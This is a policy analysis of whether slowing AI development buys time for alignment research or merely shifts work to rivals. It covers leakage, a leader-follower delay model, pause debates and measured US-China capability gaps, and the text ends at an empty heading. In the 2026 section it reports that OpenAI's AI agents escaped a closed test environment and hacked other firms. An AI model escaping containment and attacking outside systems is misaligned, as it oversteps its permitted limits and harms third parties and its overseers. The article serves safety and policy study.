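# Which kinds of delay buy useful time for AI alignment, and which only displace development

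## What does it mean for a delay to buy time?

Restrictions on chip sales, refused permits for data centres, safety laws and voluntary pauses by companies can all slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Such a delay can postpone the date when anyone in the world has a more dangerous system. It can also leave that date almost unchanged, because another company or country does the work instead, or because the delayed company later speeds up and catches up. People who want AI to be safe have argued since at least 2022 about which outcome to expect. Research on making AI safe takes time, and a delay that only moves development elsewhere gives that research little or no extra time.

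### What frontier developers do

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems in the world at a given date. A few companies build them. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) counts four big ones: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Each trains models, which are programs containing billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the developer runs vast amounts of text, code and images through the model and changes the numbers step by step until the output improves. Later rounds of trial and error teach the model to use tools and finish long tasks alone.

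AI development needs researchers, electricity, specialised chips to supply the processing power (usually called compute) that trains and runs models, and methods, meaning know-how about what to train models on and how. These inputs can partly replace one another. A better method achieves the same capability with fewer chips, and AI now does some of the researchers' work. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that in four years models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

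Slowing AI, whether on purpose or by accident, means making one of these inputs scarcer or forbidding some use of it. Compute is the easiest input to control. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, points out that frontier work depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain. A warehouse full of chips is also hard to hide, whereas researchers can move to other countries and methods can spread through publication.

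Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when no one is checking. Researchers test models for deception, study what happens inside them, and change the training when they find something wrong. The speed of this work matters relative to the growth of capability. Carlsmith argues that developers build AI in stages, and at each stage they need enough time to make sure the next stage's systems will be safe. If they run out of time at any stage where the danger is real, they fail. Handing the alignment work to AI systems makes it much faster, but it still matters how long those systems have. A delay that slows alignment research as much as it slows capability therefore gains little, and this can easily happen, since much alignment research consists of experiments on new models.

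### Friction, displacement and lead

Suppose two vans are bringing bread to a town that has none. The first is due at 8:00 and the second at 8:15, but roadworks delay the first by an hour. If the second van takes a different road, the town gets bread at 8:15, so the one-hour delay to the first van makes the bread only fifteen minutes late. If the roadworks are on the last mile, which both vans must use, the town waits until 9:00.

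The roadworks are a friction, which for AI means anything that makes development slower or more expensive, intentionally or not. The quarter of an hour between the vans is the lead, the time between the first developer reaching a capability and the next one reaching it. The second van delivering the bread that the first would have delivered is displacement, which means that the work is done by someone else, in another place, by another method, or later. The quarter-hour delay to breakfast is the frontier delay, which is how much later a capability first exists anywhere in the world because of the friction. A friction that slows only the leader can't produce a frontier delay longer than the lead, however severe the friction is.

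Delaying the leading AI developer may also slow a rival that relies on the leader's work to make progress. But if the rival is able to overtake the leader, the delay may mean that advanced AI arrives only slightly later, and from a developer the public trusts less.

People impose some frictions to slow AI, such as a voluntary pause in training. A legal limit on how fast capability may grow would be another. Most existing frictions have other purposes. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to hold back a rival power. Local authorities turn down data centres because residents object to them. Immigration rules keep researchers out of a country for reasons unrelated to their research.

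A policy's purpose is a poor guide to its effect. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that uninformed regulation readily slows broad areas of activity, usually by accident, because obstructing an activity takes much less understanding than making it work. That seems right for the activity being regulated, but it is less convincing for the world's total, since a planning board that refuses a data centre has no say over the next county. Designers of a pause can at least decide whom it covers and whether safety research may continue. If export controls target a country behind the frontier, they slow that country but not the leader, which may lengthen the lead without delaying the frontier at all.

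### Grace's case against futility

For years, people worried about AI mostly avoided the idea of slowing it. In August 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that they mixed closely with the people building AI, as if Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). Grace summarises his reasons for disliking a slowdown. It would mostly slow the United States and the friendlier companies, so reckless ones would develop advanced AI first. Coordinating the whole world looked close to hopeless. Campaigning against AI companies would feel like betrayal to colleagues whose goodwill the safety researchers needed.

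Grace replied that December. She tentatively supported near-term attempts to slow AI, though she wrote that she could go either way. She mainly objected to the assumption that slowing AI is futile and extreme, which she thought people used to avoid thinking about it. She argued that societies hold back valuable technologies quite often, and listed human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power and much medical research as examples. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can also stall over small obstacles when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases show that economic pressure is weaker than claims of inevitability imply, but they are weaker evidence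 about a technology that rival governments regard as a source of power over each other.

Grace meets that objection with some simple game theory. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth ten units. So far this is an ordinary arms race, in which building is the better choice whatever the rival does. She then adds a chance that building by anyone destroys everything both players own. Her rules give these payoffs to one of the players:

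| | No chance of disaster | 50% chance | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this player builds | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the chance of disaster is 50%, each player does best by copying the rival. Building loses six units if the rival builds and one if the rival abstains, while abstaining loses ten and zero. More generally, if p is the chance of disaster, building alone yields 9 − 20p, which is worse than abstaining once p exceeds 45%. When the rival builds, building yields −1 − 10p and abstaining yields −10, so building is better until p reaches 90%. The game is therefore an arms race below 45%, and above 90% abstaining is better whatever the rival does. In between, both players can settle on abstaining if each expects the other to abstain. Grace invented the numbers and stresses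 that real ones would put the boundaries elsewhere. She argues only that a race is not the automatic result.

Carlsmith reaches the same structure with different figures. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if a country rushes to build superintelligence, 60% if its rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing makes sense if the rival is rushing, but it adds 40 percentage points of risk if the rival is willing to wait. He also notes that this reasoning fails if the players don't believe in the risk. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever others do, and would not want an agreement under which everyone slowed down.

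In a second model, Grace deals more directly with the fear of losing to someone careless. Each side divides its effort between safety and capability, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. She sets the chance that an unaligned system causes doom at only 7%, has the rival spend nothing on safety, and assumes that a player who invests fully in safety cuts their own chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. The player still does best by putting everything into safety, because this gets the eventual winner halfway to a safe system. Most people would say that such a player should race. The result depends heavily on the 50% spillover, and it would not hold if the rival ignored published safety research.

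Grace supposes that huge efforts to slow AI development might gain only a couple of years, and thinks that would still be a lot. Safety research would continue during that time, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change very fast, as it did in February 2020 when the pandemic spread. The pessimist she has in mind is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who expected that if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. They differ little on the length of the delay but disagree about whether a year is worth having.

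### From the 2023 letter to the autumn of 2026

Three months after Grace's essay, the idea had a mass following. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. During the six months, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, with independent auditors checking compliance. Other AI research could continue. The signatories included Musk and two of the most eminent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

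Critics immediately asked whether other countries would catch up during the pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered that only the largest training runs would stop and that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. It gave no estimate of the lead. It also conceded that the rules and institutions the organisers hoped for would take longer than six months to set up.

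No laboratory paused. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed other results, among them a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law and hearings in the US Congress. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, whose executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". The letter is therefore evidence of how hard it is to get a pause by asking, but not of what a pause does.

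In 2026 the companies changed their position. OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other firms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That month 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to help develop tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress but not a halt, and Berkowitz reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours.

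Amodei did not favour a pause in 2023. The models of that time could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he saw nothing useful to do with the extra months. He compared studying them to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He now believes that researchers can learn a lot from current models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. He has an interest here, since his company spent the intervening years building those models. Still, his argument adds a condition that the 2022 debate mostly passed over, which is that even a real delay can be worth little if researchers have nothing informative to study during it.

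### Two opposed intuitions

Some people think any delay helps, because safety research makes some progress every year and a later date for dangerous AI also gives people more chances to come to their senses. Grace fairly complains that finite obstacles are often treated as worthless because they won't last forever or bind everyone. But people who think any delay helps tend to add up delays to particular companies as though they were delays to the world.

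The opposing view is that any delay only helps less careful developers. On this view, the people who slow down are those who listen to warnings, and laws restrict developers most where governments enforce them, so each restriction shifts some frontier development to people who care less. *Risk of AI deceleration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asserts that the usual proposals will not slow progress but will change where it happens and who controls it. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, applied the argument to countries on the day Amodei's essay appeared, saying that a slowdown lets adversaries without such qualms catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones before the Chinese projects pull ahead.

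Given that concession, the second intuition holds if the next developer is close behind, can continue without the leader's help, and is less careful. If the lead is long, or if the follower depends on copying the leader, a careful developer can slow down for some time without being overtaken.

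## How can a real slowdown be told from a displacement?

Work that a restriction stops can reappear in another place, with another developer, by another method or at a later date. A researcher who checks only whether data centres have moved abroad will miss the other three kinds of displacement.

### Four routes around a restriction

Relocation is the easiest form of displacement to picture. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a tax on data centres gives firms a reason to train and run their models in another state or country, and that this would happen less if many jurisdictions adopted the tax together. A firm that moves is still the same developer, presumably with the same safety practices, and its work is delayed by however long the move takes.

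If a different developer takes over the work, its safety practices may differ. In *How to think about slowing AI* (2023), AI strategy writer Zach Stein-Perlman considers how laboratories outside American rules could come to dominate. The United States might recruit too few allies, its export controls might fail to keep chips from outsiders, or laboratories inside the coalition might move outside it. Outsiders also have longer to catch up if powerful AI is still far off.

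Developers can get around a shortage of chips with better methods, but only after a delay. Chinese laboratories, for example, work hard on quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer digits so that it needs less hardware. They do so largely out of necessity, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, since testing them also takes compute.

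Finally, the work may happen later. Chips and methods keep improving during a ban on large training runs, so when the ban ends, the same money buys a more capable model than before, and progress is faster for a while than it would have been without the ban. The blogger felipecalerof calls this snapping back in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, but doesn't expect capability to return all the way to its old path.

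### The leakage rate

Climate economists have a measure for displaced activity. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' panel on climate science, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. It follows that

net reduction = gross reduction × (1 − leakage rate)

Suppose a county refuses permits for data centres that would have drawn 1 gigawatt of electricity. The owner builds 0.8 gigawatts abroad instead, and the foreign site opens six months after the refused one would have. The leakage rate is 80%, so the world loses 20% of the planned capacity and gets the rest six months late.

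The formula gives the permanent loss but leaves out the six-month delay. In the first year, the refused site would have supplied 12 gigawatt-months of computing and the foreign site supplies 4.8, so 60% is missing. Over five years the missing share is 28%, and it keeps falling towards 20%. Anyone who measures early will therefore overestimate the refusal's lasting effect.

Leakage can happen even if no one moves. The IPCC also describes a price effect, in which some countries burn less fuel, its world price falls, and other countries burn more. Something similar should happen with chips while they are scarce, since a developer that stops buying them leaves more for its competitors.

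The leakage rate can be negative, because a carbon price encourages firms to invent cleaner technology, which unregulated countries then adopt. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) found modelled rates from −8% to 90%, generally lower where a scheme covered more of the world's emissions. In AI, leakage would be negative if a restriction on the leader also slowed unrestricted developers because they had less to copy.

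The analogy with carbon is limited because the climate responds to total emissions, while the date of a new AI capability depends on whichever developer gets there first. A carbon policy with 20% leakage still achieves 80% of its aim. A restriction on AI could remove most of the world's AI computing and hardly delay the capability if one capable developer close behind the leader were unaffected. felipecalerof also points out that a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it is emitted, but computing used in frontier research is not interchangeable with computing used in a start-up. Finding out whether the frontier has moved therefore requires estimating the delay in months.

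### A model of frontier delay

The model here is an illustration built for this reference, and its numbers are not estimates. It has one leader and one follower. Without any friction, the follower reaches a given capability g months after the leader. A friction delays the leader by s months, and a share φ (the Greek letter phi) of this delay passes to the follower. Counting from the leader's original date, the leader now arrives in month s and the follower in month g + φs. The world has the capability as soon as either arrives, so

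frontier delay = min(s, g + φs)

In the example of the two bread vans, φ is 0 if the second van takes another road and 1 if both must use the last mile. In AI, φ is above 0 if the follower learns from the leader's products and publications, for example through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers gain from every new generation of American models they distil.

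Suppose the leader is delayed by 12 months and the follower was 7 months behind:

| φ | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Frontier delay | Ahead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | month 12 | month 7 | 7 months | follower, by 5 months |
| 0.25 | month 12 | month 10 | 10 months | follower, by 2 months |
| 0.5 | month 12 | month 13 | 12 months | leader, by 1 month |
| 1 | month 12 | month 19 | 12 months | leader, by 7 months |

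If the follower does not rely on copying the leader (φ = 0), the friction delays the frontier by 7 months and the follower takes the lead. If φ is 0.5, the friction delays the frontier by the full 12 months and the leader stays narrowly ahead. The effect of the same friction can therefore depend on how much the follower relies on copying.

The leader stays ahead as long as s < g + φs, or s < g / (1 − φ). For a 7-month lead, the limit is 7 months if φ is 0 and 14 months if φ is 0.5. Carlsmith calls a slowdown within this limit "burning a lead" and one that goes past it "dropping out of the race". Past the limit, each additional month of the leader's delay sets the frontier back by only φ months. If φ is 0, the extra months do not delay the frontier, although a developer that has dropped out can still publish safety research for others to use.

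Nobody has measured φ well. *America First*, a blog post from August 2026, discusses what share of any foreign release depends on American models, but its evidence is little more than a few tweets and one researcher's rough guess. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. If the lead is 6 months, that corresponds to a φ of 0.5.

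An obstacle that delays only the follower, as export controls may, lengthens the leader's lead without delaying the frontier. Anthropic argues that closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic has an interest in this policy because it competes with Chinese developers. Even if the estimate is right, the policy by itself gives safety researchers no extra time. It lets the leader slow down for longer later without losing first place, but the leader may choose not to.

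### What the model leaves out

When there are several followers, as there usually are, the frontier delay is the smallest of s and each follower's g + φs, and the closest follower may not be the one that determines it. A developer that is 5 months behind and depends heavily on copying can arrive after one that is 7 months behind and works independently.

The value of g also depends on which developers the friction covers. If one American company pauses alone, its nearest uncovered competitor may be another American company a few weeks behind. A national law covers both, so g becomes the distance to the best foreign developer. Wider coverage therefore lengthens the delay a slowdown can achieve, much as it reduces carbon leakage.

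A fixed φ is another simplification. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower advances partly by its own research, at a steady rate a, and partly by copying, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, there is less and less left to copy. The follower draws level after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt.

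If the initial gap is 100 points, δ is 13.2% a month and u is 3.9, the follower at first gains 13.2 points a month from copying and 3.4 from its own research. At that combined speed it would close the gap in 6 months. But copying yields less as the gap shrinks, falling below 3 points a month once only 20 points remain, so catching up takes 12 months in all. Gan calculated these rates from the AI Futures Project's figures of 6 and 12 months rather than measuring them. Those figures imply that copying accounts for about 80% of the follower's initial progress.

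Under the same equations, a leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead indefinitely, as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. Here that is 3.4 points a month, about a fifth of the leader's former speed. The lead still shrinks, so a full halt later could not last as long before the follower caught up.

A freeze on capability can shorten the time a follower needs to catch up if compute keeps growing. In Gan's example, both countries freeze their capability but keep installing compute. A follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, while one that broke it two years later would need only 5.7 months, although the visible gap had not changed.

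The illustration also considers only one capability, but a leader that reaches one level 12 months late may catch up and reach the next only 3 months late. It assumes, too, that developers do not react to each other. A real follower might raise more money when it sees the leader delayed, or might slow down because the race feels less urgent.

### Stein-Perlman's four variables

The length of a frontier delay doesn't show how useful the added time is. Stein-Perlman judges slowdowns by their effect on four things, two of which concern time: how long the world has before anyone deploys a critical system, and how much of that time falls in what he calls crunch time. A critical system is one powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe if misaligned, or to change the world's situation decisively if aligned. Crunch time is the period when developers have systems close to that level but have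 not yet deployed critical ones. He expects alignment research to be most productive then, and he expects developers with more time to be more willing to do the extra work of making a system safe.

The other two variables are the safety of the laboratories that end up building critical systems, and how inclined the leading developers are to coordinate instead of racing. He thinks coordination is easier when there are few leaders, when they trust each other, and when they are in the same country or in allied ones. He applied the four variables to seven scenarios in 2023:

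| Scenario | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous AI slows uniformly, as if by magic | Great | More time and a longer crunch time, with almost no downside |
| One careful leading laboratory slows now | Bad | It loses its influence and can't slow down later |
| All leading laboratories slow in crunch time | Great | The delay comes when it is most useful |
| All leading laboratories slow now | Bad | They use up the lead they will need later |
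| Strong global treaty | Great | Stops unsafe work everywhere, unless it collapses |
| Strong American regulation | Good | Stops unsafe work at home, but outsiders may overtake |
| American moratorium now | Bad | Little net delay, then faster progress and more leading laboratories |

Slowing down now and slowing down later get opposite verdicts for the leading laboratories because both use up the same limited lead. Suppose the lead is 7 months and each month of delay reduces it by half a month (φ = 0.5), so the leaders can delay by 14 months in total. If they slow down by 6 months early on, their lead falls to 4 months, which leaves only 8 months of delay for crunch time. Stein-Perlman objects to using up the lead early, when a month of delay is not yet very useful.

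That argument depends on knowing when crunch time starts. Stein-Perlman thought it had not begun in 2023 and expected systems with nearly dangerous capabilities to signal it about a year ahead. Some readers replied that it had already begun with GPT-4. Others doubted that newer models would make alignment research much more productive. The verdicts about "now" therefore apply to 2023, and someone who thinks crunch time has arrived can reach the opposite conclusion from the same variables.

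David Manheim, another participant in the discussion, raised the separate problem that the scenarios describe end states, while the way governments and companies pursue a policy affects which end state they reach. A short national moratorium might collapse and leave a more crowded race, or become the basis for a treaty. The variables are more useful for judging a particular delay than for predicting which policy will lead to one.

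### Five tests

The model and Stein-Perlman's variables together yield five questions to ask about any friction.

1. Does the frontier move? The measure is when the best system anywhere reaches a given capability, compared with when it would have done so otherwise. Nobody can observe the second date, so it has to be inferred from the delay to the leader, the size of the lead and the follower's dependence. Fewer chips or data centres in one country are not enough to show a frontier delay.

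2. Does the more careful developer stay ahead? The order changes once the leader's delay exceeds g / (1 − φ). How much that matters depends on who overtakes. If the follower is just as careful, the change costs little safety, and if the leader was the reckless one it may even help.

3. Does the delay fall when safety work is most informative? By Amodei's account, a pause in 2023 would have failed this test, because the models of the time had too little to teach.

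4. Does the delay survive its own end? A pause may postpone the next model by six months and still leave crunch time no longer than before. If faster progress afterwards coincides with crunch time, the pause will have made that period shorter.

5. Can safety research continue meanwhile? One proposal from the AI Futures Project would stop frontier training by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for safety experiments. Another would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all of the safety work, so that they gained little by disguising capability research as safety research.

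Coordination does not need its own test. It affects how many developers a slowdown covers, and therefore how far away the nearest uncovered developer is. It also makes later slowdowns easier to arrange, but those need to be judged separately.

A delay can come at the right time for safety research and still increase the danger by changing who is near the front. Gan simulated a cap on the risk the leader may take each month, which slows the leader most when its systems are most dangerous. If the follower is ignored, the cap cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But with the follower racing, it raises the global chance from 80% to 97%, because the follower, which does half as much for safety, catches up while capability is high. If the leader instead devotes a fixed 5% of its compute to capability research and 25% to safety throughout, the global chance falls to 41%, mainly because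 of the larger share for safety. These percentages come from assumed inputs and are not forecasts.

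## How far do followers trail the leading developers, and how much do they depend on them?

A leading developer can slow down for as long as its lead lasts, and for longer if the followers depend on its work. Researchers have measured the lead many times, with estimates ranging from about one month to 14 months, but they have barely measured how much followers depend on the leader.

### Measured gaps

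Most estimates of the gap compare models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into an index of general capability. American companies have developed every model at the frontier of that index since 2023, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, it puts the average gap to the best closed models at four months in the first part of 2026. The two comparisons overlap because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models.

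In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) used a simpler method, counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the figure was 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

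The US government has its own estimate. In April 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. CAISI (2026) treated AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty d, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models by fitting ability and difficulty scores to their results on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

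People who just use the models notice much less difference. *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) says that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found American and Chinese models nearly equal. The finding rests on a public leaderboard where users compare two answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, about 40 points (2.7%) more than the best Chinese model. The percentage means little because the ratings have an arbitrary zero point. On the scale these leaderboards normally use, a 40-point lead means voters prefer the leader about 56% of the time. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) mentions that voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini about as often. Models can therefore get similar votes and still differ considerably on hard tasks.

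### Why the estimates differ

The same model's measured gap can be three or four times as large on one benchmark as on another. The Kimi K3 figures below come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026). The six-month figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from a reader's reply to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*.

| Chinese model | Smaller estimate | Larger estimate |
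|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2 months, on benchmarks DeepSeek reported | 8 months, on CAISI's benchmarks |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.2 to 1.6 months, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months, on Epoch AI's index |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | 2 months, on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 6 months, on Epoch AI's index |

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results. Two of them are not public, so developers could hardly have trained for them. DeepSeek V4 scored 96% to 97% on well-known mathematics contests, about as well as GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a private set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

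Chinese models are strongest at coding. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Kimi K3 matched the best American models on some coding benchmarks but did worse than a seven-month-old American model on research-level mathematics.

The gap also looks wide in hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by British and American government teams, including how often the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). In October, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight model six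 to seven months behind on cybersecurity. These figures deserve more weight than a tie in web design, because the purpose of a delay is to postpone dangerous capabilities.

News reports often give the gap between the US and China as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These percentages don't measure the gap in time, since 3% of a test score may represent a few weeks of work or most of a year, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

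Nearly all the estimates also compare release dates, although a capability exists as soon as a developer has it internally. Anthropic's employees had access to its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, though scaling01 warns that this may have been an earlier version. Chinese companies also hold models back, which partly offsets the error in the measured gap. scaling01 guesses that the American lead is still about a month longer than release dates suggest, because safety testing takes longer in the United States.

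A follower's lag can be measured by how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, or by how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. By the first measure, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind. By the second, the two fastest-improving Chinese companies would match Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its announcement if their trends continue, and the trend for Chinese models as a whole gives 11 months. A leader considering stopping today needs the second number, which can only be forecast.

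Four to eight months is a reasonable range for the lead if a slowdown covers all American companies, and the upper half of that range seems more likely for dangerous capabilities. A company that slows down alone has almost no lead. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had just matched a Claude model that was less than two months old.

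### What followers take from leaders

Some of a Chinese model's ability comes from Chinese chips, researchers and data, and some comes from the United States. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists the American sources as smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage, returning researchers and help from American models. Export controls mainly affect the chips. The other American sources determine how much a follower loses when the leader stops producing anything new.

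Methods spread even when their inventors publish little. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several laboratories had their own within months, some using several times less compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after learning it was possible.

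*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a closed laboratory makes an advance, and others work out what it did and copy it. The paper finds that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. But it measures the time needed to match the first closed model of an era, and the leaders have moved on by then, so faster copying need not mean a shorter lead.

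Epoch AI doubts that copying methods could make up for having a tenth of the compute. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy the leaders' results. Leaders also read what followers publish, and they seem to gain more than they lose when staff move. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even adjusted for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

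Theft of model weights could matter more than any of this, because it would give a rival the leader's current model immediately. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if rivals can steal weights, and says that the companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is slower than theft and easier to detect. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest where R1 scored 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI concludes, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

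*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, argues that followers depend less on the leaders. On this account, companies mostly use distilled answers to start a model's training, and the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Chinese laboratories distil because it is cheaper than paying experts to write examples, and China has plenty of experts who could write them. Epoch AI agrees that followers still have to do their own reinforcement learning. If both are right, ending distillation would raise followers' costs and slow them for a while, but would not stop them.

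### Allegations and restrictions in 2026

Anthropic made public accusations in February and June 2026. It said that four Chinese companies had used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. A think tank's report from October, SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, lists the number of exchanges, each being a prompt and its answer:

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
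|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

Alibaba allegedly used almost 25,000 accounts for distillation over about six weeks. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Some users reach American models through "transfer stations", which pass on requests and hide who sent them, though not everyone who uses one is distilling.

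SCSP treats the counts as allegations by the provider, which no outsider has verified. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. The counts cover different periods. Distillation is a standard technique that American companies also use, and the complaint is about the false accounts and the lack of permission. Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about chip supply.

The number of exchanges collected is weak evidence of dependence. DeepSeek allegedly collected about half a per cent as many as Alibaba, yet in May CAISI called DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. Either a small number of well-chosen answers is enough, or DeepSeek's progress came mostly from other sources.

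In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their rules against training outside models on their output, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers*. EconoTimes expects delays in China, where Zhipu may not release GLM-5.5, due in November, until 2027, and Moonshot may release a major model every 12 months or more instead of every six. It will be hard to tell from such delays how much followers depend on the leaders, because new American limits on chips arrived at about the same time and could also cause delays.

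### Would followers slow down too?

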